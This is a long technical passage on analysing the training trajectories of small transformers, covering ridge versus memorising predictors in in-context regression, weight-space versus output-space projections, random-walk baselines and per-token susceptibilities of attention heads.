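All 24 networks started from the same random weights, so their curves also start at the same point.

The components now describe differences between runs as well as change over time. Suppose two runs leave the origin at the same pace, one heading straight for outputs $a$ and the other for $b$, where $a$ and $b$ are equally long. Write $m = (a+b)/2$ for their midpoint and $d = (a-b)/2$ for half their difference. When both runs have covered a fraction $s$ of the way, they are at $s(m+d)$ and $s(m-d)$. The joint components then lie along $m$ and $d$, with variances

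$$\mathrm{Var}(s)\,\|m\|^2 \quad\text{and}\quad \overline{s^2}\,\|d\|^2 .$$

If the checkpoints are evenly spaced along the path, the factor is 1/12 for the component that measures shared progress and 1/3 for the component that measures which solution a run is heading for. The second component gets four times as much weight for its length, so it can easily be among the leading components even when the two solutions are fairly similar.

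### Ridge regression and the memorising predictor

The task is the regression problem described earlier, with a hidden rule $\mathbf t$ of eight numbers and 16 inputs per sequence. The noise in the answers has variance $\sigma^2 = 0.125$. The runs differ in the number of rules that appear in training, called the task diversity, $M$. It ranges from 1 to 32,768, and one further run gets a new rule for every sequence, so its diversity is infinite. Each larger pool of rules contains all the rules in the smaller ones, so one rule is common to all the finite pools, and the probe sequences all use it.

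There are two natural ways to estimate the rule from the pairs seen so far. Ridge regression looks for the rule that fits those pairs, with a mild preference for small numbers:

$$\hat{\mathbf t}_{\text{ridge}} = \big(X^{\mathsf T}X + \sigma^2 I\big)^{-1}X^{\mathsf T}Y .$$

Here the rows of $X$ are the inputs seen so far and $Y$ lists their answers. This is the best possible method when every sequence has a new rule.

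With a finite pool, a network can do better by memorising the pool and working out which of its rules is in use. The best method averages the known rules, giving more weight to those that fit:

$$\hat{\mathbf t}_M = \frac{\sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m\,\mathbf t_m}{\sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m}, \qquad w_m = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j \big(y_j - \mathbf t_m\cdot x_j\big)^2\Big) .$$

Its full name is the discrete minimum mean squared error (dMMSE) predictor. Both methods predict the next answer by applying their estimated rule to the new input.

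A one-number version shows how they differ. Suppose the pool contains only the rules 1 and 2, and the network has seen four pairs, each with input 1.

| Answer in all four pairs | Ridge estimate | dMMSE estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| 1.4 | 1.36 | 1.04 |

dMMSE is slightly better when the rule is in the pool. When the rule is new, it sticks to the nearest rule it knows, and more examples only make it more certain. The two methods come closer together as the pool grows, because a large pool has a rule near almost any new one.

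### Curves that bend towards ridge and leave it

Carroll and colleagues found three kinds of curve. With very few rules, the network goes directly to dMMSE. With 362 rules or more, it goes to ridge and stays there until training ends. Between 16 and 128 rules, the curve first bends towards ridge, then turns away and ends at dMMSE. They call this transient ridge. The change between kinds is gradual. The curves bend more as the number of rules grows, and the runs with 182 and 256 rules end between the two predictors.

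The first component follows each network's loss on the shared rule, so it roughly measures progress. The second follows the difference between dMMSE and ridge. Carroll and colleagues stress that they found this difference without using either predictor in the analysis, but the example with two runs makes this less surprising. Twelve of their runs end at dMMSE and ten at ridge, so a joint analysis was likely to find an axis separating them. The runs with 16 to 128 rules are more informative. They move along this axis towards ridge and then come back, which nothing in the method forces them to do.

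The loss on new rules supports this reading. In the same runs, it falls towards the loss of ridge and later rises towards that of dMMSE, a pattern Panwar and colleagues briefly reported in 2024. The network's critical time is the step where this loss is lowest. The next table adds the number of training sequences per rule the network had seen by then, at 1,024 sequences per step.

| Rules in the pool | Critical time (step) | Sequences per rule by then | Predictor at the end |
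|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,570 | 164,000 | dMMSE |
| 32 | 3,180 | 102,000 | dMMSE |
| 64 | 9,200 | 147,000 | dMMSE |
| 128 | 14,700 | 118,000 | dMMSE |
| 256 | 29,700 | 119,000 | In between |
| 362 | 28,300 | 80,000 | Ridge |
| 1,024 | 145,300 | 145,000 | Ridge |

For the runs that stay at ridge, the critical time doesn't mark a departure, only the lowest point of a nearly settled curve.

These times also help answer the random-walk objection. All 24 runs used the same checkpoint schedule, so a turn produced by the schedule should come at about the same checkpoint in each. Instead, the turn comes at about step 2,600 with 16 rules and about step 14,700 with 128.

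### Loss against complexity

dMMSE always has the lower training loss when the pool is finite, so it is easy to see why a network would end there. The puzzle is why it would approach ridge first. Carroll and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between loss and complexity that shifts during training. They borrow it from Bayesian statistics, using the same free energy formula that motivated the stage boundaries in the previous section.

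Let $u$ be weights that implement ridge and $v$ weights that implement dMMSE, with losses $\ell$ and local learning coefficients $\lambda$. After $n$ examples, the log-odds that a Bayesian learner gives to the region around $u$ over the region around $v$ are roughly

$$\log\frac{p_n(u)}{p_n(v)} \approx \big(\ell(v)-\ell(u)\big)\,n + \big(\lambda(v)-\lambda(u)\big)\log n .$$

As before, the simpler solution can win at first, but the more accurate one wins eventually. A smaller loss gap delays the switch. With an LLC gap of 20, the switch comes at about 20,000 examples for a loss gap of 0.01 and about 250,000 for a loss gap of 0.001.

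This gives a prediction for each kind of curve. For a small pool, dMMSE should be both simpler and more accurate, so the network should not approach ridge first. As the pool grows, dMMSE has more rules to store and less advantage in loss, so the network should switch from ridge to dMMSE later. For a large enough pool, training should end before the switch happens.

The measurements agree with part of this. The loss gap between the two ideal predictors shrinks as the pool grows. For small pools, the LLC of the fully trained network rises with the number of rules, and it passes the LLC of the infinite-diversity network at about the point where transient ridge begins. Some runs with smaller intermediate pools also show a jump in the LLC near their critical time, as expected if a complex solution is replacing a simple one.

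Other measurements fit the explanation less well. The final LLC stops rising once the pool exceeds 32 rules, but it should keep rising if the explanation is right. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the networks may only partly implement dMMSE for these pools. For larger intermediate pools, the jump near the critical time is weak or absent, possibly because a general fall in the LLC hides it. The final checkpoints of runs with small pools are meant to represent dMMSE, but the sampling had not fully settled for them. No run with a large pool reaches dMMSE, so nobody could measure dMMSE's LLC where it should be highest under this explanation.

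The formula also can't predict when changes will happen during training. Before seeing any examples, ridge always predicts zero, whereas dMMSE predicts from the average of the pool. With 362 rules in the pool, that difference alone should make dMMSE's loss about 0.0014 lower, averaged over the 16 predictions. After the 153.6 million sequences of a full run, the formula would favour ridge only if the LLC gap were more than 11,000. In Hoogland and colleagues' smaller regression model, the LLC estimate rose by only about 170 before it began to fall. Carroll and colleagues use the formula only for qualitative predictions, and say the principle that governs gradient training is still unknown.

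### Why the high-diversity runs stay at ridge

A Bayesian learner would eventually move away from ridge regression for any finite pool of rules. The networks with 362 or more rules didn't, and Carroll and colleagues consider several possible reasons without settling on one.

The networks may be too small to implement dMMSE well for large pools. Smaller versions stopped leaving ridge at slightly lower diversities, which is some evidence for this. Storage is probably not the limit, because 362 rules amount to 2,896 numbers and the network has 2.65 million weights, but comparing every rule with the examples may be harder than storing them.

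Training may also have been too short, but the critical times near the threshold come long before the end of training. The network with 128 rules began to leave ridge after about 118,000 sequences per rule. The network with 362 rules had trained on that many per rule by about step 41,600, yet stayed at ridge for the remaining 108,000 steps.

Another possibility is that the networks become less able to change. The LLC falls late in training in all runs, and in the smaller regression model a similar fall accompanied the collapse of many internal weights. One could test this by continuing to train a network that has settled at ridge, but with only 64 rules. If it moved to dMMSE about as readily as a new network does, loss of flexibility would not be the reason.

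Finally, gradient training may simply not follow the Bayesian rule. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, propose a different version of the trade-off that makes numerical predictions. They treat a network's output as a weighted average of a memorising and a generalising predictor, with log-odds in favour of memorising of

$$\eta = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L - \Delta K .$$

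$N$ is the amount of training, $\Delta L$ is the loss advantage of memorising, and $\Delta K$ is its extra complexity, which they estimate by compressing the code and data for each predictor and raising the compressed sizes to a fitted power. The constants $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ come from fitting the model to real networks. Setting $\eta$ to zero gives the time when the two predictors are equally weighted:

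$$N^* = \left(\frac{\Delta K}{\gamma\,\Delta L}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)} .$$

Evidence for memorising builds up more slowly here than in the Bayesian formula. If $\alpha$ were 0.5, for example, halving the loss advantage would quadruple the time needed. As the pool grows and the two predictors become almost identical, that time can grow without limit.

With three fitted constants, the model explained about 97 per cent of the variance in regression transformers' predictions. Wurgaft and colleagues also found, in a simpler task about drawing coloured balls from urns, that networks trained at high diversity keep drifting slowly towards memorising. The runs that seem to stay at ridge may therefore be leaving it too slowly to notice.

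Their model predicts that $N^*$ grows faster than the number of rules. Carroll and colleagues' critical times are consistent with this when measured by the summed learning rate, which grows by a factor of about 130 for a 16-fold increase in rules, from 16 to 256. The number of steps grows by a factor of only 11.6, but the learning rate was still rising during all of those steps, so later steps were larger. The two measures also differ because the critical time marks the start of the move away from ridge and $N^*$ marks its midpoint.

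The number of rules may not be the right variable, because in most experiments adding tasks also leaves less training data for each. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) separates the number of tasks from the data per task. When each task kept its share of the data, the networks continued to retrieve known tasks at every count tested, up to 256. Wider networks could also retrieve more tasks before switching. The comparison between 128 and 362 rules suggests that data per task isn't the whole reason in the regression runs, though those runs weren't designed to test this.

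In *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, Turnbull and Simon (2026) trained 12-layer transformers on pools of 256 rules, keeping the number of tasks and the data per task fixed and changing only the statistics of the pools. A random pool from a Gaussian distribution has the right mean and spread only approximately, and its higher-order statistics also deviate by chance. Turnbull and Simon corrected the mean and spread in every pool, then reduced the fourth-order deviation in some. Networks trained on a pool with 30 per cent of the usual fourth-order deviation took longer to start memorising, and those trained on a pool with none stayed near ridge for the whole run.

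They explain this with a theory of kernel regression, a method that combines fixed features and, as it gets more data, learns simple parts of the best solution before complicated ones. The simple parts of dMMSE depend on the mean and spread of the pool, and together they come close to ridge. The complicated parts depend on the higher-order statistics, which shrink as the pool grows. This would explain why networks trained on large pools take so long to move away from ridge. It also implies a small pool can be enough for generalisation if its statistics are right. A simple model trained on four carefully chosen rules, each with three numbers, generalised almost perfectly and had not memorised the rules after a billion samples.

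Under this account, ridge is an unfinished version of dMMSE, whereas Carroll and colleagues describe the two as competing solutions. Both accounts predict a curve that passes near ridge on its way to dMMSE, so the projection can't distinguish between them. The experiment with altered pools is better evidence, and it supports Turnbull and Simon's account of what makes a network start to memorise. However, their theory covers only linear regression with Gaussian inputs, and a preference for simple parts is itself a kind of trade-off between loss and complexity.

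### Advantages and weak points of the joint plot

The known predictors are probably the most useful addition, because a bend towards one of them suggests what the network is computing. Without them, a bend in a single curve has no obvious meaning. Closeness in a plot can be misleading, so Carroll and colleagues also measured each network's distance to both predictors using all 8,192 predictions. These distances show which networks actually resemble ridge at their critical time.

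That check matters because the first two components explain only 27.5 per cent of the variance, although such a low figure is less worrying for 24 runs than for one. If the runs were independent random walks with a common start and the same step lengths, the first 23 components would each explain an equal share, so two of them could explain at most about 9 per cent. The real runs clearly share some directions of change, as expected when they learn related tasks. Still, the main plot leaves out almost three-quarters of the variance, and the choice of checkpoints visibly changes the curves.

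Marked predictors help only if they match the strategies the networks use. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) found in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* that after in-context learning faded, their networks settled on a hybrid of memorised and in-context strategies. Such a network could appear between two marked predictors without resembling a simple mixture of them.

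The probe sequences all use one rule, so they also leave it unclear whether the networks with 182 and 256 rules are halfway between ridge and dMMSE on every rule or have memorised some rules and not others. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) uses a measurement that could separate these cases. It compares the network's loss on each training task with that of a generalising predictor, and a lower loss for the network suggests that it has memorised the task.

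The evidence also comes from one family of networks. The three other architectures that Carroll and colleagues tested are smaller two-layer transformers, and their component scores over time look very similar to those of the main network. Every run starts from the same weights, which makes the runs easier to compare but doesn't show how much the curves would vary with different starting weights. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same method could compare runs with different random seeds. That comparison would be a good way to check whether the turning points in one run's curve recur in others.

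### Later uses

Joint projections can also hide differences between runs. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) fitted one analysis to the training of every size of Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints. Models of different sizes followed overlapping paths on the leading components, and the differences between sizes appeared in lower components, which looked more like noise. A plot of the first two components would make the models seem to develop in the same way, even though their final checkpoints differ more from each other than consecutive checkpoints of one model do.

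*Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to a single training run of a small language model, with one curve for each of several datasets, such as computer code or legal text. Each curve's coordinates were susceptibilities, which measure how each of the model's 16 attention heads responds to a small shift towards that dataset. Three components explained 98 per cent of the variance, but this isn't comparable with Carroll and colleagues' 27.5 per cent, because there were only 16 coordinates and the heads mostly moved together. The first component, which explained 86 per cent, had weight on every head. The second separated the induction heads from the other heads in their layer, which agrees with another analysis of individual tokens at the end of training.

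## Projecting weights instead of outputs

Essential dynamics starts from a list of numbers for each checkpoint, which can be the network's weights instead of its outputs. Researchers already have the weights saved and don't need probe inputs to get them. Many early plots of neural network training used weights. But weights and outputs from the same run can give very different curves, because some changes to the weights affect the outputs a lot and others don't affect them at all.

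### How weight changes become output changes

Let $w$ be the list of weights and $f$ the list of outputs on the probe inputs. The Jacobian $J$ is a table with one row per output and one column per weight, and each entry is the rate at which that output changes with that weight. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{df}{dt} = J\,\frac{dw}{dt} .$$

The outputs therefore stay constant whenever $J$ times the weight velocity is zero, however fast the weights are moving. Hoogland and colleagues' language model has 3,355,016 weights and 10,000 recorded outputs, so at least 3,345,016 independent directions in weight space leave every recorded output unchanged for small movements. Most of these directions would probably change the model's predictions on other text, but others change nothing on any input.

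The network $f(x) = abx$ is an example of the second kind. It has two weights, $a$ and $b$. On the single probe input 1, its output is $ab$ and its Jacobian is $(b, a)$. The settings $(2, 0.5)$ and $(1, 1)$ are 1.12 apart in weight space, but both give an output of 1, so they are the same point in function space. If the weights move between them along the curve $ab = 1$, the output stays at 1.

Ordinary training can cause this movement. Suppose the correct output is 1 and gradient descent starts at about $(1.94, 0)$. It reaches $(2, 0.5)$ after moving a distance of about 0.5. A little weight decay then slowly reduces $a^2 + b^2$ from 4.25 towards 2, its lowest value on the curve, which brings the weights close to $(1, 1)$. The weights move more than twice as far after the network learns the function as they did during learning. When learning ends, the path in weight space turns through a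 right angle and the path in function space stops.

Weight changes that don't alter the outputs can still affect later learning. Under gradient descent, the outputs follow $df/dt = -K\nabla_f \ell$, as in the earlier discussion of developmental landscapes, where $K = JJ^{\mathsf T}$. For this network $K = a^2 + b^2$, so it falls from 4.25 to 2 as the weights move to $(1,1)$. If the correct output then changed, the network would at first learn the new one less than half as fast as it would have before the move.

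A change in the weights can also affect learning without changing the outputs. When $a = 0$, the output is 0 for any $b$. If $b$ grows from 0.1 to 1, the network doesn't move in function space, but $K$ rises from 0.01 to 1, so the network can learn a hundred times faster.

### Many sets of weights for one function

Larger networks have the same freedom. *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2017) points out that a network with ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, behaves the same if we multiply one layer's weights by 10 and divide the next layer's by 10. Doing this at every checkpoint would multiply the variance of the first layer's weights by 100 and divide the second's by 100. The leading components would then describe almost only the first layer, even though the network's outputs at each checkpoint would be unchanged.

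A network also computes the same function if hidden units, or attention heads in the same layer, swap places along with their connections. The language model has two layers of eight heads, so reordering the heads alone gives $(8!)^2$, or about 1.6 billion, equivalent settings of its weights. This doesn't matter within a single run, because applying the same reordering to every checkpoint leaves the distances between them unchanged. But two runs that learn the same function will normally implement its parts in different units and heads, so their weights can be far apart.

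Lipton (2016), in *Stuck in a What?*, plotted weight paths under several conditions that help separate these effects. In one experiment, Lipton trained five networks from different random weights, and in another, five networks from the same weights with the data in different orders. In a third, Lipton trained one network for 10 epochs, or passes through the data, then made five copies and trained each on its own ordering. Copies of one network begin with their units in the same places, so their later separation is more informative than the distance between networks with unrelated starts.

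### Early plots of outputs

In *Why Does Unsupervised Pre-training Help Deep Learning?*, Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2010) plotted outputs instead of weights because a network's units are interchangeable. They wanted to know whether pre-training, which here meant first training each layer without labels, led networks to different solutions. At each checkpoint during training, they joined a network's outputs on all the test images into one long vector. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, has 10,000 test images, and the network has one output per digit, so each vector contains 100,000 numbers.

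Erhan and colleagues plotted 50 networks with pre-training and 50 without on the same axes. The two groups started in different regions of function space and stayed there. Within each group, the paths first moved together, then separated after about seven epochs and never came close again. The researchers took this as a sign that each network was heading for a different local minimum. Test error improved little after the seventh epoch, so much of the separation came after the networks had learned most of what would help on new images.

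These plots used the nonlinear methods t-SNE and Isomap instead of principal components. t-SNE is designed to keep neighbouring points together, but it can make a continuous path seem to jump, and long distances in its plots mean little. Isomap, which preserves the overall layout better, placed the pre-trained networks in a much smaller region than the others. *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold* (2023) later found that image classifiers with many different designs follow similar low-dimensional paths in the space of their predictions.

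### Early plots of weights

*Visualizing Deep Network Training Trajectories with PCA* (Lorch, 2016) applied principal component analysis to the weights of two small image classifiers. One had 145,578 weights and was trained on CIFAR-10 for 5,000 steps, with a checkpoint every five steps. The other had 431,080 weights and was trained on MNIST. In every successful run, the first component rose steadily, while the second rose and then fell, usually peaking near the halfway point. Some pairs of components traced circles or Lissajous curves.

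Lorch suggested that the oscillations might come from momentum, which makes each step partly continue the previous one and can make a network swing around a minimum. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein's analysis of random walks later offered a simpler explanation, which also accounts for the turn at the halfway point. Momentum did visibly change the paths, from jagged at low values to smooth arcs at high values.

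Li and colleagues used the method to draw the paths of a nine-layer image classifier over contours of its loss. A random axis captures almost none of the movement, because the typical cosine between two random directions in $n$ dimensions is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi n)}$, which is 0.002 for Lorch's smaller network. The first two principal components captured between 40 and 90 per cent of the movement.

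Li and colleagues attributed this to wide, nearly convex regions of the loss. Their figures alone don't support that explanation, because two components also explain 76 per cent of the variance in a long random walk, which has no loss to descend. Their plots are more useful as a warning that a path can turn without the network starting to learn anything new. In some runs, the network circled a solution while the learning rate was high, and cutting the learning rate put a kink in its path.

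### Gradients in a small subspace

A related line of work looked at the direction of each step instead of the whole path. Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, computed the loss's Hessian and took as many of its steepest directions as there were classes to distinguish. They then measured the share of the gradient's squared length that lay in those directions:

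$$f_{\text{top}} = \frac{\|g_{\text{top}}\|^2}{\|g\|^2} .$$

Gur-Ari and colleagues measured the share of the gradient's squared length that lay in the subspace spanned by the top eigenvectors of the loss Hessian, with one eigenvector per class. For a small MNIST network, this subspace had ten dimensions out of about 90,000. The share started low and soon came close to 1, and the same happened in two larger networks trained on CIFAR-10. The subspace also changed little after about 100 steps. They suggested that learning might mostly take place inside it.

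Later experiments contradict that suggestion. *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) trained networks normally and then confined the training steps to the steep directions, and the loss stopped falling. When the steps excluded the steep directions, the loss fell just as it did in normal training.

This is probably because the part of each step in steep directions mostly goes back and forth. Suppose each step has length 1 and 95 per cent of its squared length is in steep directions, so the rest has length 0.22. If the steep part reverses at every step and the rest always points the same way, after 100 steps the steep part has cancelled out and the rest has moved the network a distance of 22. A direction can therefore dominate individual steps without contributing to the overall path.

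Training also seems to need far more directions than a plot can show. *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) sorted directions by how strongly the trained weights depend on the starting weights, then restricted training to some of them from the start. Training worked with roughly 300 to 1,000 well-chosen directions, but failed in the large group along which training leaves differences in the starting weights almost unchanged.

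### Weight paths of transformers

Recent studies of transformers often report that a single component dominates the weight path. In *Optimizer-Induced Low-Dimensional Drift and Transverse Dynamics in Transformer Training*, Xu (2026) trained a model with 51 million weights on short stories, replacing a tenth of the texts with a test of recalling a value paired with a codeword. Xu measured the weights' movement from their starting values without subtracting the average. In both runs, the first component held 78 to 81 per cent of the squared movement in each of the model's eight blocks.

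A random walk gives almost the same figure. Without centring, component $k$ of a long walk with equal steps holds a share of

$$\frac{8}{\pi^2(2k-1)^2} ,$$

which is 81 per cent for the first component and 9 per cent for the second. Xu also repeated the analysis after scaling the movement at every checkpoint to length 1, and a walk comes close to those results too.

| | PC1 | PC2 |
|---|---|---|
| Xu's model, original lengths | 79% | Not listed |
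| Random walk, original lengths | 81% | 9% |
| Xu's model, lengths scaled to 1 | 71 to 72% | 12% |
| Random walk, lengths scaled to 1 | 70% | 13% |

The dominance of one component is therefore poor evidence that training follows a special direction. Xu also found that, early in training, the model's movement over 200 steps had a cosine of about 0.15 to 0.32 with the component, and compared this with a noise level of 0.01. But the component is computed from those same movements, so even in a random walk with 50 checkpoints, the early steps would have a cosine of about 0.2 with it.

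Other results do distinguish the model from a random walk. The main directions of the first 4,000 steps and the last 6,000 had a cosine of 0.32, whereas a random walk would give nearly zero. Around step 5,100 the model also began to move backwards along its overall main direction. Xu had doubled the weight of the codeword task at step 4,000, so the later change of direction is hard to interpret. But the early direction was already fading before step 4,000, so the new weighting can't be the whole explanation.

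The shape of the path also depended on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into steps. Xu used AdamW, which averages recent gradients and rescales them separately for each weight. With plain stochastic gradient descent, the path was nearly straight, even when the model reached the same validation loss. The shape of a weight path can therefore reflect the optimizer as much as what the model has learned.

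*Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) compared its results with random walks. It studied grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and much later generalises to new ones. The first component explained 68 to 83 per cent of the variance in the attention weights' paths, which was 5 to 20 standard deviations above the share for random walks. High-dimensional random walks all give nearly the same share, so a difference of a few percentage points can amount to many standard deviations. A modest steady drift in the weights would be enough to produce such a difference.

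Weights can be more informative when a study links them to a particular ability. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* reports that the small transformer's improvement at predicting line breaks coincided with low-rank updates to its attention weights. A low-rank update changes a weight matrix in only a few independent ways, so researchers have fewer changes to examine. Smaller starting weights also slowed the transition. The $abx$ network behaves similarly because $K$ is small when both $a$ and $b$ are small.

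### Weights that keep moving after behaviour settles

The clearest comparison of movement in the two spaces comes from the Pythia language models. In *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, Kishino and colleagues described each checkpoint by the log-probabilities it gave to 10,000 texts. They then measured how squared distance grows with the number of steps since a starting point $t_0$:

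$$\|z_t - z_{t_0}\|^2 \propto |t - t_0|^{c} ,$$

where $z$ stands for either the weights or the log-probabilities. A random walk has $c = 1$. Between steps 120,000 and 130,000, the exponent was 0.83 to 1.1 for the weights and only 0.15 to 0.33 for the log-probabilities, across five sizes of model. When the time interval grows tenfold, the squared distance between weights therefore grows about 7 to 13 times, but the squared distance between log-probabilities only about 1.4 to 2.1 times.

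This bears on the random-walk objection because late in training these models' weights spread out much as a random walk does, but their predictions do not. We would expect an exponent near zero if the predictions mostly jittered around a fixed position.

Kishino and colleagues suggest that the many equivalent arrangements of hidden units may explain the difference. That is probably not enough by itself, since a network would normally have to move its weights a long way to get from one arrangement to another. A continuous freedom like the one in $abx$ is a more likely explanation, because it lets the weights drift a little at every step.

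Weights don't always drift so freely. *Representational drift in a code model* (2026) examined one layer of OpenCoder, a language model for programming. The model's learning rate $\eta$ was constant for most of training, and its optimizer moves each weight by about $\eta$ per step. If the steps were independent, each weight would therefore move about $\eta\sqrt{D}$ in $D$ steps. Over intervals of 20,000 to 30,000 steps, the weights moved 65 per cent of this distance early in training and 30 per cent late in training, so the steps cancelled each other more as training went on.

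Drift can also have a direction and produce turning points. *Basic facts about language models during training* (2023), a report from the AI company Conjecture, followed smaller Pythia models. The size of the weights in their feed-forward layers rose quickly, peaked between about 20,000 and 40,000 steps, and then fell, though it fell less in larger models. Their distance from the starting weights followed a similar pattern. Conjecture suspected that weight decay was the cause, and suggested that growth in the normalisation weights, which usually aren't subject to decay, might compensate. If so, this is the movement from $(2, 0.5)$ to $(1, 1)$ on a much larger scale, and the turn needn't mark a new stage of learning.

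### One run in both spaces

Hoogland and colleagues made the only direct comparison so far between the two projections for one of the small transformers studied this way. They plotted the first four component scores of the regression model's weights, as well as those of its outputs, beside the scores of a simulated random walk. They remarked of the plots as a group that many scores resemble the walk's only during certain stages, but they did not discuss the weights separately or look for forms in the weight curve.

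The comparison therefore doesn't show whether the model's stage boundaries also appear in its weights. A good period to check would be after step 40,000, when the normalisation weights collapse. A projection of all the weights could miss this collapse, since normalisation weights are usually a small fraction of the total, so projecting each type of weight separately would be a fairer test.

### Choosing between them

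| Change | Visible in weights | Visible in outputs |
|---|---|---|
| The network learns something the probe inputs test | Yes | Yes |
| The network learns something they don't test | Yes | No |
| One layer grows and the next shrinks to compensate | Yes | No |
| Internal parts form before they affect predictions | Yes | No |
| Two runs learn the same function with their units in different places | Appears as a difference | No difference |

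Outputs are better than weights for comparing runs with different random initialisations or architectures, and for studying behaviour. Their main weakness is that someone has to choose the probe inputs. Kishino and colleagues found that different random samples from the same text collection gave consistent distances, but they did not test text from other domains.

The weights can also change in ways that prepare the network for later learning but don't yet show in its outputs. Hoogland and colleagues take the early links between the language model's attention heads as a sign that the foundations for induction were in place well before the outputs measurably changed. A projection of the weights at least includes such changes, although much larger changes in other weights may obscure them.

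Weights are therefore most useful within a single run, when the question is about internal structure or the optimizer, or when nobody knows which inputs to test. Projecting only the relevant part of the network helps, as does using combinations of weights that rescaling doesn't change. In the $abx$ network, that means following $ab$ instead of $a$ and $b$. In a standard attention head, it means following the product of the query and key matrices, which determines where the head attends.

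If both weights and outputs were recorded, plotting how far each moves between checkpoints would show when their rates of change differ. If the weights move quickly while the outputs barely change, the network may be drifting, building toward a later change in the outputs, or learning something the probe set doesn't cover. New probe inputs can test the last possibility. To distinguish the first two, a researcher could undo the weight changes in a copy of the network, continue training, and see whether the next ability appears later than in the original.

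## Maps of development from susceptibilities

Essential dynamics plots each checkpoint as one point. In 2025, researchers at Timaeus began to draw a separate map for each checkpoint, in which each point is a token in its context. A point's coordinates are the attention heads' susceptibilities to a small shift of the training data towards that token, instead of towards a whole dataset. An essential dynamics trajectory can suggest when a network changed, but its components are often hard to interpret. In the newer maps, tokens that the network predicts in similar ways should lie close together, so researchers can see which tokens a change involves.

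### From sampled weights to a vector

Take a checkpoint with weights $w^*$, one attention head $C$, and a token $y$ that follows a context $x$. The sampler behind the local learning coefficient (LLC) collects settings of the weights near $w^*$, this time changing only the weights of that head. For every sampled setting $w$, Baker and colleagues record the rise in the model's overall loss, $L(w)-L(w^*)$, and the excess loss on the token, $\ell_{xy}(w)-L(w)$. The susceptibility is minus the covariance of the two:

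$$\chi^C_{xy} = -\mathrm{Cov}\big[\,L(w)-L(w^*),\;\; \ell_{xy}(w)-L(w)\,\big] .$$

Suppose the sampler returns four settings, and we follow two tokens, A and B.

| Sampled setting | Rise in overall loss | Excess loss on A | Excess loss on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| Average | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.6 |

The covariance is 0.04 for A and −0.02 for B, so the susceptibilities are −0.04 and 0.02. Damaging this head worsens the prediction of A more than that of the average token, which suggests that the head helps to predict A. Baker and colleagues call this "expression". B becomes easier to predict when the head is damaged, so the head seems to hinder the prediction of B, which they call "suppression". Repeating the calculation for all 16 heads of the small language model gives each token in context a vector, or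 point, in 16 dimensions.

The name comes from physics, where magnetic susceptibility measures how strongly a material responds to a weak magnetic field. The "field" here is a change in the data. If a fraction $h$ of the data consists of extra copies of the token, the overall loss becomes $L + h(\ell_{xy}-L)$, and the sampler favours slightly different weights. Differentiating the average loss rise $\phi$ with respect to $h$ gives

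$$\frac{1}{n\beta}\,\frac{\partial \langle \phi\rangle}{\partial h}\bigg|_{h=0} = -\mathrm{Cov}\big[\phi,\; \ell_{xy}-L\big] ,$$

where $n\beta$ is the sampler's setting for how strongly it favours low loss. A researcher can therefore estimate the response to a change in the data without making the change. Susceptibilities for single tokens should also average to the susceptibility for a whole dataset. Baker and colleagues found a correlation of 0.958 between the two, and a slope of 9.79 where the theory predicts 10. Both sides of that comparison use the covariance formula, so it tests the sampling and the arithmetic, not the prediction about a real shift in the data.

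The code also departs a little from a plain covariance. It takes the average excess loss on the token from a separate set of samples in which all of the model's weights vary. This adds the term

$$\langle\phi\rangle_C\,\Big(\langle \ell_{xy}-L\rangle_{\text{all}} - \langle \ell_{xy}-L\rangle_{C}\Big) .$$

If the excess loss on A averaged 2.5 with all the weights varying, the extra term would be 0.2 × (2.5 − 1.5) = 0.2, which is five times the size of the covariance and has the opposite sign from A's susceptibility. The all-weights average is the same for every head, so this term may make the heads look more alike than they are.

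### Word boundaries, induction and brackets

Baker and colleagues computed susceptibilities for the fully trained small language model, sampled 20,000 tokens from each of their datasets, and ran principal component analysis on each layer separately.

| Component | Share in first layer | Share in second layer | Main contrast between tokens | Heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC1 | 95.3% | 99.1% | Word starts and spaces against word endings, closing brackets and induction patterns | All move together |
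| PC2 | 1.8% | 0.4% | Induction patterns against word endings | Induction circuit against the rest |
| PC3 | 0.7% | 0.1% | Closing brackets at one end | Includes three heads known to help match brackets |

Baker and colleagues count a repeated pair of tokens as an induction pattern only if the second token follows the first at most 5% of the time in ordinary text. They also exclude a list of very common tokens.

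PC1 suggests that the model's heads respond together to whether a token begins or ends a word. PC1 may be so large partly because of the shared term in the estimator. Recomputing the components with a plain covariance would show how much that term contributes.

PC2 holds less than half a per cent of the variance in the second layer, but it picks out the two previous-token heads, a head that attends to the current token, and the two induction heads, which earlier work had identified by other means. It did so in all four training runs, even though different heads play these roles in each. This is good evidence that a component can matter even with a tiny share of the variance.

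Baker and colleagues also checked that the components stayed stable across ten fresh samples of tokens. But they used the same sampled weights each time, and every token's susceptibility comes from the same few chains of weights. An unrepresentative chain would shift all similar tokens in the same direction and could create a spurious group. Repeating the analysis with new chains would therefore be a more demanding test than drawing new tokens.

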